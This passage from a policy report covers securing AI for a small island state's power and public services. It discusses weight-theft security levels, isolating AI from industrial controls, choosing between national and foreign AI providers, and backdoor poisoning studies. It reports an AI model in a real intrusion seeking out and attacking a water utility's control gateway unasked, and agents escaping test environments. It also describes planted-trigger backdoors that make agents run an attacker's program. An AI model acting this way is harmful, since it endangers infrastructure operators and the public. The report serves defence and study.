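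RAND's own limits are much stricter. At SL3, RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server where staff run their own code on the weights. At SL4, it suggests that all of a protected site's network connections together should release no more than about 5% of the size of the weights each year, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

| File | At 10 megabits a second | At 50 gigabytes a year | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
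|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 terabyte | 9 days | 20 years | 285 years |
| Large model at 4 bits, 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 5 years | 71 years |
| Island's model, 200 megabytes | 160 seconds | 35 hours | 3 weeks |

The method relies on answers being much smaller than weights. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 260 English words, a second. That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular public service, so how much a limit disrupts work probably depends greatly on how many people the model serves. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

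For SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave a fully isolated network, counting every disk and document. That would be enough to steal the 4-bit copy in five months, so the protection depends heavily on the people who must approve each transfer. The SL5 Standard requires a physical limit on the data leaving each weight enclave but lets the company set it. It suggests reducing outgoing data by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

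A much lower limit on outgoing data could protect the island's forecasting server, since the 24 figures in a daily forecast need only about 100 bytes. It would not protect the copies of the weights on training computers and backup disks, and no such limit can stop an intruder from sending in altered weights.

### The costs its supporters concede

Supporters of this approach do not claim that it is cheap or convenient. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels do, and SL4 would let the security team veto product decisions. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work already break the SL3 rules because they need full access to the weights. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers might be unable to connect a diagnostic device during a serious fault.

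Thiergart warns that dividing information among staff as strictly as US government programmes do would be prohibitively costly for AI companies. Government clearance is too slow for them, many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart also leaves open whether a company could still serve a model under SL5. RAND's later design partly resolves this question, but only for data centres with limited connections.

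Guarding the file may also not be enough, because a rival who learns the techniques that make training more efficient can train a strong model without stealing one. Between 2012 and 2023, advances in these techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An employee can give some of these techniques away in a short conversation, which a data limit would not prevent. Protecting them from the strongest states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues acknowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

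### What a small state gains from it

The island owns no weights of this kind and could not afford SL5. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would come to $50,000 for each of the island's 400,000 inhabitants. The power company could not meet SL3 either, because RAND's benchmark requires a security team of at least two dozen people and the company has three.

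Supporters can reply that the island depends on companies that do own such weights. If an intruder stole the model behind the island's assistant, the assistant would keep working, but the intruder could remove the safeguards from the copy and use it to help attack the island's operators. An intruder who altered the weights could do more direct harm. The control room and the helpdesk use the same model, so one hidden change could affect both, along with the provider's customers in other countries.

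This reply gives the island a good reason to care about its provider's security, but a weaker reason to want SL5 in particular. RAND designed its levels to prevent theft, while the island has more to fear from false answers and lost service. Some of the measures help with both. For example, SL3 includes frequently comparing running software with a protected reference copy, and RAND notes that owners could extend this check to the wider system's integrity. But the SL5 Standard forbids outside connections, so a model inside an SL5 network could not answer the island's questions. A provider that moved its best model there would have to withdraw it from customers or offer them another.

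## The case for limiting what AI can reach and control

Industrial control engineers concentrate on the failures the island has most to fear, false answers and lost service. They design a plant assuming that any part may fail, and many would treat an AI model the same way. They would assume that an intruder may already have compromised the model, and arrange the plant so that the model still cannot cause physical harm. The guidance that CISA and its eight partner agencies published in December 2025 largely takes this approach. The agencies expect incidents despite operators' best efforts, and they hold people, rather than tools, responsible for physical safety.

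Limiting what a model can reach and control does not require anyone to know in advance why it might misbehave. An intruder may have poisoned its data, conditions may no longer match those it learned, or it may do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER about recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools as well as answering questions) escaped from test environments and attacked real companies. Simonovich regards the attacks as side effects of the agents pursuing another goal and wants infrastructure operators to treat them as near misses.

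### The levels of the Purdue model

The Purdue model ranks a plant's devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners use it to show where operators already run AI or might run it.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move equipment | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process automatically | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
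| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models that look for early signs of faults and alert staff |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site, including records of past measurements | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, and analysis of plant and office data together |

An error at a low level can have physical effects within moments, whereas at level 4 a person usually has to act on the error first. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because of the risk of hallucination. On the island, the demand forecast belongs at level 3 and the assistant at level 4.

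The levels protect a plant only if no connection skips the barriers between them. A controller with built-in AI that needs the internet connects level 1 directly to a supplier's computers, bypassing all of those barriers.

### Sending data out without letting the AI in

An AI system can get plant data in two ways. It can log in to the control network and fetch the readings, which requires an account and an open inward connection. Anyone who takes over the AI system can then use both. Alternatively, a computer inside the control network can push out copies of the readings on a schedule, and the AI works only on the copies. CISA and its partners prefer the push design because it gives the AI no standing access to the equipment. Where data must cross into the business network, they advise one-way transfer through a storage area whose contents staff can audit.

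A firewall can restrict traffic to one direction, but a wrong setting or a software flaw may let an intruder send traffic the other way. A hardware one-way gateway has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so an intruder with a stolen password cannot send a command back through it. The gateway does not keep the exported data secret, and it does not stop attacks that bypass it through a forgotten modem or an infected memory stick.

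It also blocks useful traffic. The island's scheduling program needs the forecast, so some data has to travel inwards. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, includes hardening the boundary of the control network and limiting the impact of a compromise among its principles. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Ginter, whose company sells one-way gateways and so has an interest in the subject, welcomes its advice to abstract the instructions that a control network receives from outside, which means accepting a simple value in place of a full command. The island's scheduling program could accept a file of 24 numbers, each between 60 and 140 megawatts, and reject everything else. An intruder on the forecasting computer could then still send a wrong number but could not send a program.

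### Approval, hard limits and fallback

CISA and its partners recommend different kinds of human approval depending on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the procedure they already use for approving changes. If it directly influences control, a problem may escalate before anyone notices. The agencies therefore advise adding points where a person must intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with that of a second sensor.

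Hard limits do not depend on anyone paying attention, provided they sit in a separate device or program that the model cannot change. Suppose the island's evening peak is 120 megawatts, and a fixed rule requires the company to keep 20 megawatts of running capacity above the forecast, equal to the output of its largest generator. If slow data poisoning lowers the forecast by 10%, to 108 megawatts, the company runs 128 megawatts and still meets demand. Without the rule, it would be 12 megawatts short and would have to cut off customers.

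The false forecast still does some harm by reducing the spare capacity from 20 megawatts to 8. If the largest generator failed, the company would be 12 megawatts short. But the intruder now needs a second failure to cause a shortage. The company pays for this protection in extra fuel every evening.

Operators also need a way to continue without the AI. The agencies advise them to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to write the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI into their safety and incident procedures. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from the actions of staff and other machines.

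National plans for isolation go further. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to maintain critical services for three months with vital operational technology cut off from the internet and all other networks. The Directorate (2026) has since told them to develop and test plans for doing so. CISA's programme of the same name calls for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators planning for this should assume that telecommunications and suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access to the controls, as TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control security, says the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges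 OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026).

If the island were cut off, an AI service hosted abroad would be unavailable from the first hour. The island's power company can therefore use the rented assistant for convenience but cannot let any vital service depend on it.

### What operators should demand of suppliers

Operators cannot limit an AI feature that they do not know they have bought. CISA and its partners tell them to demand the following from suppliers of operational technology:

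- a contract that gives explicit details of every AI feature
- a software bill of materials, with an account of where the AI models come from and who hosts them
- notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on the operator's data that covers where it is stored, how it travels, how it is encrypted and whether the supplier may train on it
- an answer on whether the product can run on the premises or without a constant connection to the supplier
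- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

A small buyer may have little power to insist on all of this, especially when only one company supports the equipment. The last two demands are probably the most valuable to the island because its engineers can test them, while they would have to take the supplier's word for most of the others. Before paying for a new controller, the engineers can unplug its network cable, turn off the AI and see whether the controller still runs the pump.

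### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe a similar design called bounded deployment. The operator limits the AI system's authority, its connections and how far the damage from a mistake can spread. The AI has narrow permissions and reaches tools only through an intermediary. Staff approve important actions and can roll changes back. The researchers want this design to be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

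In their electricity-grid scenario, an attacker tampers with a document and the operator's assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The harm does not stop with one bad switch. The action may alter protection settings or the assumptions behind generator scheduling, which puts stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools reuse the same false information, and the operator and the supplier may be unsure who should respond. The safeguards that the researchers call for could interrupt these events at several points:

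1. Staff check where a document came from before the assistant can use it. This catches a forged notice, but may miss one that the attacker planted at the genuine supplier.
2. The assistant can read and recommend, but has no permission to operate a switch.
3. A recommendation outside normal procedure goes to a more senior engineer, along with its source and any conflict with other documents.
4. If the engineer approves it anyway, a separate control blocks any action that would break a fixed safety limit. A harmful action within the limits still goes ahead.
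5. Staff follow a prepared plan to disconnect the assistant, trace which other tools used the false information and return to a known procedure.

The study also proposes five criteria for judging whether a security technique will work in a real plant.

| Criterion | What an operator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How long does it take from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff have confirmed that it is contained? |
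| Explainability and interpretability | Can staff tell in time whether to trust, escalate or override a recommendation? |
| Adversarial robustness | Does the system stay safe when an attacker combines several methods? |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Can the operator trace each component and quickly roll back a suspect one? |
| Incident response | Can the team isolate the model and preserve evidence while the service continues? |

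The first criterion changes how an operator should judge a detector. Suppose a detector on the island flags a dangerous instruction in one second. Staff then take 4 minutes to notice the alert, 10 to understand it, 15 to get approval and 5 to act and confirm the result. Containment takes 34 minutes, so if a pump overheats in 20 minutes, a faster detector would not save it, but an automatic cut-off would.

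The study synthesises 226 published sources and did not test these designs in a plant. The researchers drew on 157 sources for new AI capabilities in attack and defence but only 23 for failures that spread between systems, and they describe the evidence on these failures as sparse. They list bounded deployment among the subjects that need further research, so the case for it rests more on engineering reasoning than on measured results.

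### The island's control-room assistant

The power company cannot inspect the rented model behind the assistant, but it can limit what the model is able to affect.

A computer in the control network could send new fault reports through a one-way gateway every 15 minutes. The assistant would search these reports and the equipment manuals. Network diagrams and control logic would stay in the control network, since CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with models hosted by outside parties. The control room's document store would be separate from the helpdesk's, so that text from a citizen could not appear in the assistant's answers to engineers.

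The assistant would run on its own screen, with no connection to the controls. An engineer who wanted to follow its advice would write an ordinary switching order and cite the relevant page of the manual. A colleague would check that page in a local copy and take a reading from an instrument that the assistant could not influence. Interlocks, which physically or electrically prevent dangerous combinations of switch positions, would work as before. If the telecom company's cable broke, engineers would search the local manuals themselves.

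An intruder who fully controlled the foreign model could still read the fault reports and mislead an engineer, but could not open a circuit breaker. This arrangement suits a security team of three because, once it is in place, most of the protection comes from the absence of connections, which nobody has to monitor at night.

### The attack on a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 an intruder entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, then used AI to look for a way into the utility's control systems. The attack was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of attack materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine those from the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts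 written by AI.

Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, which connects plant systems to office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the intruder had not asked Claude to look for industrial controls. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target and noticed that its login required only a password. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the operational technology.

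The original investigation does not show that segmentation worked, though headlines such as OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* might suggest it did. The intruder could reach the gateway's login page from the office network, and a password stopped the attack there. A correct guess might have given the intruder some control over equipment. A one-way gateway in the same place would have let readings out and made the guess useless. Dragos found no evidence of a breach, but it worked from recovered attack materials, so this does not prove that none occurred.

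The case shows that a utility can no longer count on intruders failing to recognise its control equipment. This intruder had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, yet the AI found the gateway within hours. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* concludes that water utilities now have much less time between a first break-in and possible effects on their operations. Dragos argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators need monitoring inside the control network. Dragos sells such monitoring, but a case in which the outcome depended on one password supports its argument. Because the AI belonged to the intruder, the case does not show whether an operator can contain its own compromised model.

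American evidence makes a clearer case for removing exposed connections. In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies warn that attackers are using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against industrial controllers. The scripts threaten controllers that are exposed to the internet or on poorly segmented networks. The agencies think the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. To reduce the risk, the agencies recommend a buffer network between office and plant networks and, where appropriate, one-way gateways for exporting measurements. Drives & Controls (2026) reports that an earlier warning, about attackers linked to Iran, came before news of cyberattacks on water utilities in at least seven US states.

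### Approval under pressure

Human approval is probably the weakest of these measures. Thapa and colleagues describe automation bias, in which staff rely too much on an automated system and fail to intervene when it is wrong. They expect persuasive answers from language models to make this worse. If the island's assistant gave 20 recommendations a week and one in 500 was dangerous, staff would see a dangerous one about every 25 weeks. By then they would have seen hundreds of good ones and concluded that checking was a waste of time.

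False alarms lead staff to ignore the AI. If a maintenance model checks 200 machines a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 730 false alarms a year. If there are also ten real faults a year and the model detects them all, only about one alarm in 74 is genuine, and operators may dismiss it.

A second approver helps little if both people are reading the same answer from the same assistant. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. This makes approval more independent of the AI, but staff may not have time for it in an emergency. The company should therefore put its most important restrictions into hard limits and use approval for decisions that leave time to check. Neither measure reliably stops bad advice that looks normal and stays within the limits.

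### Fading skills and lost benefits

Staff can fall back on manual operation only if some of them still know how to do it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose these skills. The island's company could run one evening a month without the forecast or the assistant. With twelve control-room operators working in pairs, each would practise only twice a year, which may be enough for planning generation but seems too little for restarting the grid after a blackout.

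Isolation also deprives the operator of some of AI's benefits, although fewer than it may seem. Maintenance prediction needs data from the plant but no control over it, so a one-way link preserves nearly all its value. The greater loss is in fast control. When a cloud passes over a solar farm, a battery may have to respond within seconds, too fast for a person to approve each adjustment. The Purdue table allows small pre-trained models at level 1, so the island could let one adjust the battery within limits held in a separate controller. Its engineers would have to test every update and carry it in by hand, so the model would be out of date more often.

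Remote support is harder to replace. If the supplier cannot connect to a faulty turbine, a technician may have to fly in, and the island could wait days for a repair that once took an hour. The company could open a supervised connection for each repair and unplug it afterwards. Ginter notes that the British guidance is meant for medium-sized and large industrial sites. The island's smallest pumping stations have no staff to supervise such connections, so they may be safer with simple controllers that have no AI and no outside link.

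## The case for national control and the case for large foreign providers

An operator can limit what an AI system controls without owning the system, as the island could with its rented assistant. Who should own and run the AI behind public services is a separate question. Some favour national control, and others favour large foreign providers. Estonia and Malta, two of the smallest members of the European Union, both use foreign AI, but on different terms.

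### What a state gains by running its own AI

A state that runs its own AI decides who may use it and who may read the data. Disputes about the data go to its own courts, and no foreign company or government can cut the service off. Renting AI from a foreign provider weakens the state's control in each of these areas. The University of Tartu notes in a project application that when agency staff use outside AI services, the data leave Estonian jurisdiction and often the EU's. The agency then has no control over how the provider processes or logs them.

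Small states have particular reason to fear being cut off from foreign AI models because they have little to bargain with. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, quotes a regional AI developer who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Such a cut-off is plausible, since the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models in June 2026. The commentary recommends that small states rely less on outside suppliers without trying to become AI superpowers.

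Supporters also say that foreign models work badly in small languages. According to IEŚ (2026), a Polish research institute, 63% of Estonian users receive incorrect or distorted responses from the most popular language models. The figure is a share of users, so it does not show how often answers are wrong. Kalle Kuusik, the Estonian head of the language-technology company Tilde, says in Äripäev's *Eesti ehitas digiriigi. Aga kes kontrollib selle tehisaru?* (2026), an article Tilde sponsored, that a model can speak correct Estonian without understanding the country's public services or legal terms. He wants the state to pay for language data that specialised companies, presumably including Tilde, could turn into products, rather than build every model itself. Better data would probably improve foreign models too, so the language problem is a stronger argument for publishing Estonian text than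 for owning servers.

Even a determined small state cannot control everything its AI systems depend on. In *AI at the gates* (Tallinn University of Technology, 2025), Tauno Otto argues that locally governed software can give Estonia some autonomy, and Maksim Jenihhin recommends open models. But Estonia depends on foreign chips, and Jenihhin warns that losing access to the best ones could stall its development. Losing access to chips does harm more slowly than losing a rented service, because installed chips keep working after exports stop.

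### What large providers offer

Keeping one security specialist on duty day and night takes more than four people working 40 hours a week each. The island's power company has three in total. A large provider can spread the cost of a much bigger team over thousands of customers. It can also fix a flaw once for all of them, whereas an agency with its own system has to hear of the flaw, test the fix and install it. According to the University of Tartu, an agency that assembles its own AI system must choose, host, configure, secure and update every component, and agencies without the skills may end up with duplicated and uneven systems.

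Renting also gives a state access to stronger models than it could download. Estonia works with OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason, according to Emerging Europe's *The Baltic vanguard*.

Helilaid, Sikkut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selection of owner and provider of a digital service* that security depends on the requirements and checks the state imposes, and that software is not safer because the state built it. They also expect a provider with many customers to find problems faster and charge each customer less. The Estonian government requested the guide, and two technology industry associations contributed significantly to it. The guide deals with private companies in general, many of them Estonian, so its argument applies only partly to a foreign AI company whose own government may order it to stop providing the service.

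A provider's security team also protects only the provider's systems. The agency still has to manage its accounts and decide which documents the assistant may read.

The two camps are largely worried about different failures, which a rough calculation can compare. Suppose that a rented assistant has a 1% chance each year of a long cut-off and a 2% chance of a serious break-in. An assistant run by the island's own staff has no chance of a foreign cut-off but a 6% chance of a break-in. If a cut-off costs C and a break-in costs B, the expected harm each year is

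rented: 0.01C + 0.02B

run locally: 0.06B

Running it locally is better only if C is more than four times B. A citizens' helpdesk is unlikely to meet this test, since staff can answer the telephone instead, but a service that the power supply depends on might. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the right choice can differ between two services in the same country.

### What Estonia builds and what it buys

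The Estonian Information System Authority, known as RIA, runs much of the state's shared digital infrastructure. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU programme, RIA's core responsibilities include electronic identity, online voting and X-Road, a system that organisations use to exchange data. All three rely partly or fully on open-source software. Agencies had been developing their own login services before RIA built TARA, a shared one for most of the state's online services.

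These systems control who gets access and how data move, but Estonia still depends on foreign companies, as every public authority uses Microsoft products. X-Road signs, encrypts and logs the data that institutions exchange. But a language model usually needs readable text to answer a question, so X-Road cannot stop a foreign provider from reading what an agency chooses to send it.

RIA's *How to make public services more resilient* describes how the authority is duplicating power supplies, connections and data centres while assessing what it must build and operate itself and what it can buy as a fully managed service. RIA will soon have more to decide. ERR News' *Estonia to bring core public IT services under a single agency* reports that RIA will absorb another state IT agency on 1 January 2027 and develop a common approach to AI in public services.

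Helilaid and colleagues give officials a test in three parts. Officials first compare the full cost of building and buying over three to five years, including maintenance, security and the time of existing staff. They then look for suitable products and for companies willing to compete. Finally they list the risks and ask whether contract terms can reduce them to an acceptable level. The state may not hand over core functions such as legislation and the administration of justice, though companies may supply software that supports them. For services that must not stop, the guide suggests:

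- a long notice period before the provider may end the service
- state ownership of the data, available at any time in a standard format
- a copy of the source code deposited with a notary
- a plan for the state or another company to take over quickly
- contracts with several providers that are physically independent of one another

Estonia used a code deposit with DreamApply, a small company whose software handles foreign students' university applications. A deposit would hardly work for a leading language model, because the provider would have to hand over its secret weights and the state would need enough AI chips to run them. For a rented model, the realistic safeguards are a second provider or an open-weight model.

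### The Bürokratt assistant

RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Bürokratt as a virtual assistant that understands everyday Estonian, helps citizens find information about public services, and passes them to an employee when it cannot help. By the time of a national audit, Bürokratt had cost more than €6 million and ten public bodies used it, which works out to over €600,000 each. By October 2025, 18 bodies used it, according to Apolitical, which found few published figures on results.

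The Estonian state owns Bürokratt's basic platform and publishes its code. Microsoft and the company Net Group helped build a prototype component, according to RIA's *Virtual assistant brings the benefits of technologies to every citizen* (2022). Microsoft (2023) later described adapting Bürokratt to run on cloud services such as its own Azure. Owning the code lets Estonia move the assistant between its government cloud and a commercial one, but it does not determine who holds the weights of any language model the assistant uses.

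Helilaid and colleagues count chatbots among the "convenience services" that the state may not need to develop specially, and they recommend bringing more private companies into Bürokratt. A state that followed their test strictly might not have built Bürokratt.

### Aruait and control over access

Estonia is also preparing for AI agents that deal with public services on a person's behalf. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* sets out a €1 million project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It has four areas of work:

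- checking whom an agent represents and what it may do
- deciding what public bodies need to know about an agent and whoever is responsible for it
- setting common requirements for secure cooperation between agents and public services
- testing one complete service process

RIA separates permission to read information from permission to act. For example, an agent allowed to look up a person's permit could not submit a new application without further permission, and a person might still have to sign it. People must be able to withdraw permission, and records must show what the agent did and under whose authority. A related project covers the citizen's side, including digital identities for agents.

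RIA warns that public services could otherwise come to depend on foreign proprietary systems. Under its plan, a citizen could presumably still use a foreign agent, but the Estonian state would decide what that agent could reach. This form of national control is much cheaper than building a model. The plan is at an early stage, and in late October 2026 RIA had not yet announced a date for consulting suppliers.

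### What Estonia's auditors found

The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) shows how hard it is even for a small state known for digital government to run its own AI. In a review completed in December 2024, the auditors questioned 58 public bodies, and 48 replied. A government list included more than 130 AI systems, but the bodies that replied had fewer than 30 in active use.

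Shortages of money and skills were common obstacles, and seven bodies had abandoned planned systems because of one or the other. EU grants often paid for building a system but not for maintaining it, which makes later security updates harder to fund. A plan for shared AI infrastructure on the government cloud, originally due in September 2023, still did not exist.

Forty-one of the 48 bodies used ready-made foreign AI tools, and 35 were using or had used ChatGPT. Thirty-three had no internal rules for such tools. The auditors said this could lead to data leaks or unauthorised access, though they knew of no major security incident involving AI.

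Data can therefore leave the country through employees' browsers regardless of national strategy. Kaspar Korjus, an adviser to the government's AI programme, said in January 2026 that civil servants would use these tools anyway, either "quietly and insecurely, or openly and safely", according to Estonian World's *Estonia bets on artificial intelligence to offset demographic decline*. Clear rules and approved accounts would probably reduce this risk sooner than a national model could. ERR News' *Estonia's AI program gets €11M boost but no immediate economic return expected* reports that the government has since planned €1.055 million for AI-related legislation and automation in the public sector, including licences.

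### Malta's agreements of May 2026

On 16 May 2026 Malta launched a free online AI course and a partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone aged 14 or over who completes the course, which takes about two hours, receives a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority developed the course with the University of Malta.

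The parties did not disclose the price. The Next Web (*Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT*, 2026) calculates that ChatGPT Plus for all 540,000 residents would cost roughly $130 million a year at the retail price of $20 a month, but expects the real cost to be far lower.

The agreements cover public literacy and personal subscriptions. They do not give either company control of Maltese infrastructure, or Malta control of the companies' models or data centres. If OpenAI withdrew, residents would lose a useful tool, but nothing in the agreements suggests that their water or electricity would stop. Malta's choice is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about critical services.

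In the government's statement, Microsoft's Tilemachos Moraitis mentions Malta's investment in the previous year to introduce Copilot across the public service and train staff. This detail matters more to operators because civil servants may put government information into the tool, and losing access to it could interrupt their work.

### Arrangements in between

A small state can combine local control with outside help in several ways. The table compares four of them with the island's present arrangement. It assumes that the regional service runs an open-weight model.

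| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the data | Who must patch | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign provider, hosted abroad | Provider | Agency and provider, and governments that can compel the provider | Provider, except for the agency's own accounts and software | Provider or its government |
| Open-weight model on local servers | Agency | Agency and its contractors | Agency | Agency or its own government |
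| Foreign model in a local data centre | Provider | Agency and provider, and governments that can compel the provider | Provider, except for the agency's own accounts and software | Provider, its government or the host state |
| Regional shared service | Shared body | Agency and the shared body's authorised staff | Shared body | Shared body or the country that hosts it |
| Two providers with a tested switch | Each provider holds its own | Agency and whichever provider receives the request | Each provider, while the agency patches the switch | Either can stop its own service, but the other can take over |

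Bulgaria, a larger country, uses a national AI model called BgGPT in its tax agency. The research institute INSAIT developed BgGPT from Google's Gemma 3. The agency's system uses only open-weight models and runs on its own hardware to prevent data leaks, according to Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model*. Google cannot remotely disable a downloaded copy of Gemma, but Bulgaria still depends on outside developers for better base models.

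The hardware does not have to be enormous. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The island would want a second machine in another building in case the first failed. Staffing would be harder, because the agency would need people to patch all the software around the model and check the downloaded weights for tampering.

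**A foreign model in a local data centre.** Microsoft's Azure has data centres in London and Cardiff. Defra, the UK's environment department, says in its *Azure AI Foundry evaluation for UK government adoption* that stored data can remain in the UK. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that US companies control in other countries. A local data centre would help the island if its cable broke, provided that logins and licence checks also worked locally. However, an island of 400,000 people may be too small a market for a provider to build one.

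Small states could share a regional AI service. Estonian researchers are using the LUMI supercomputer in Finland to teach open models better Estonian, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. This shares the cost of training, but not the cost of running a public service every day. If five states like the island each paid for one security specialist, they could just about keep one on duty at all hours. They would depend on the host country and the cables to it, and would need to agree in advance whose requests came first in a crisis.

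The agency could use two providers and regularly test switching between them. It would keep its documents and instructions in its own systems and send every question through a small program that could reach either provider. Once a month, it could move all traffic to the second provider for an evening and compare the answers to 100 fixed questions. Without such tests, staff might discover during an emergency that an account had expired or that the second model did not follow their instructions correctly. Switching would not help if both providers were American and one US order covered both, or if the island's only cable broke.

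Two providers are probably the best choice for the island's helpdesk, since most questions concern public information and a small team can manage the work. Employees could still handle personal cases, such as disputed bills. The case for a local open-weight model is stronger in the control room, where engineers may need to search fault reports when the cable is down. Until someone can maintain that model, searching the local manuals is safer.

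## Can training data and downloaded models be trusted?

An agency that downloads an open-weight model for its control room is relying on strangers, who trained the model on far more text than anyone could read. The power company knows more about its own forecasting model, but that model learned from the readings of meters all over the island. In either case, someone could have altered the model before it went into service, and the operator usually cannot rule this out by examining it. The operator can make tampering harder and, for some models, compare the results with measurements that the intruder does not control.

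### Why good test scores do not rule out a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on inputs with known answers and count the mistakes. If a backdoor's trigger is not among those inputs, the test measures only the model's normal behaviour. Suppose someone has trained the island's forecasting model to predict 15% too little whenever three successive readings from one substation are in a certain ratio. Staff test the model on 365 past evenings. If that ratio never occurred on those evenings, the model scores as well as one without the backdoor.

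Testers can rarely try every possible trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, and trying 1,000 a second would take almost 4,500 years. The trigger might instead be a phrase or a date, and testers would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when they saw it.

Poisoning that works without a trigger is easier to notice, but only if the test data are clean. If staff test the model on readings from the same falsified meters, its low forecasts match the low readings, so it scores well. In March 2026, NCSC-NZ published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of New Zealand and seven other countries, which warns that such a comparison is invalid.

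### The experiment with 250 planted documents

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, very large models would be hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models generally received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

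The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. One person could write 250 web pages, so poisoning looks feasible for attackers with few resources, provided the pages get into the training data.

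The experiment has several limitations. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and easy to notice. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

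They did test a more harmful behaviour by poisoning that later stage directly. They fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a small set of examples, so that a trigger made the models comply with dangerous requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would find it harder to reach this data, which developers usually collect privately.

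### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, another group that included Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor with more serious effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the initial training text and kept all later training clean. When an agent met the trigger, it was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

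The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a chosen victim's computers. For a power company, the equivalent might be the name of its control software. The table shows the share of test requests on which the attack succeeded when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training text.

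| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
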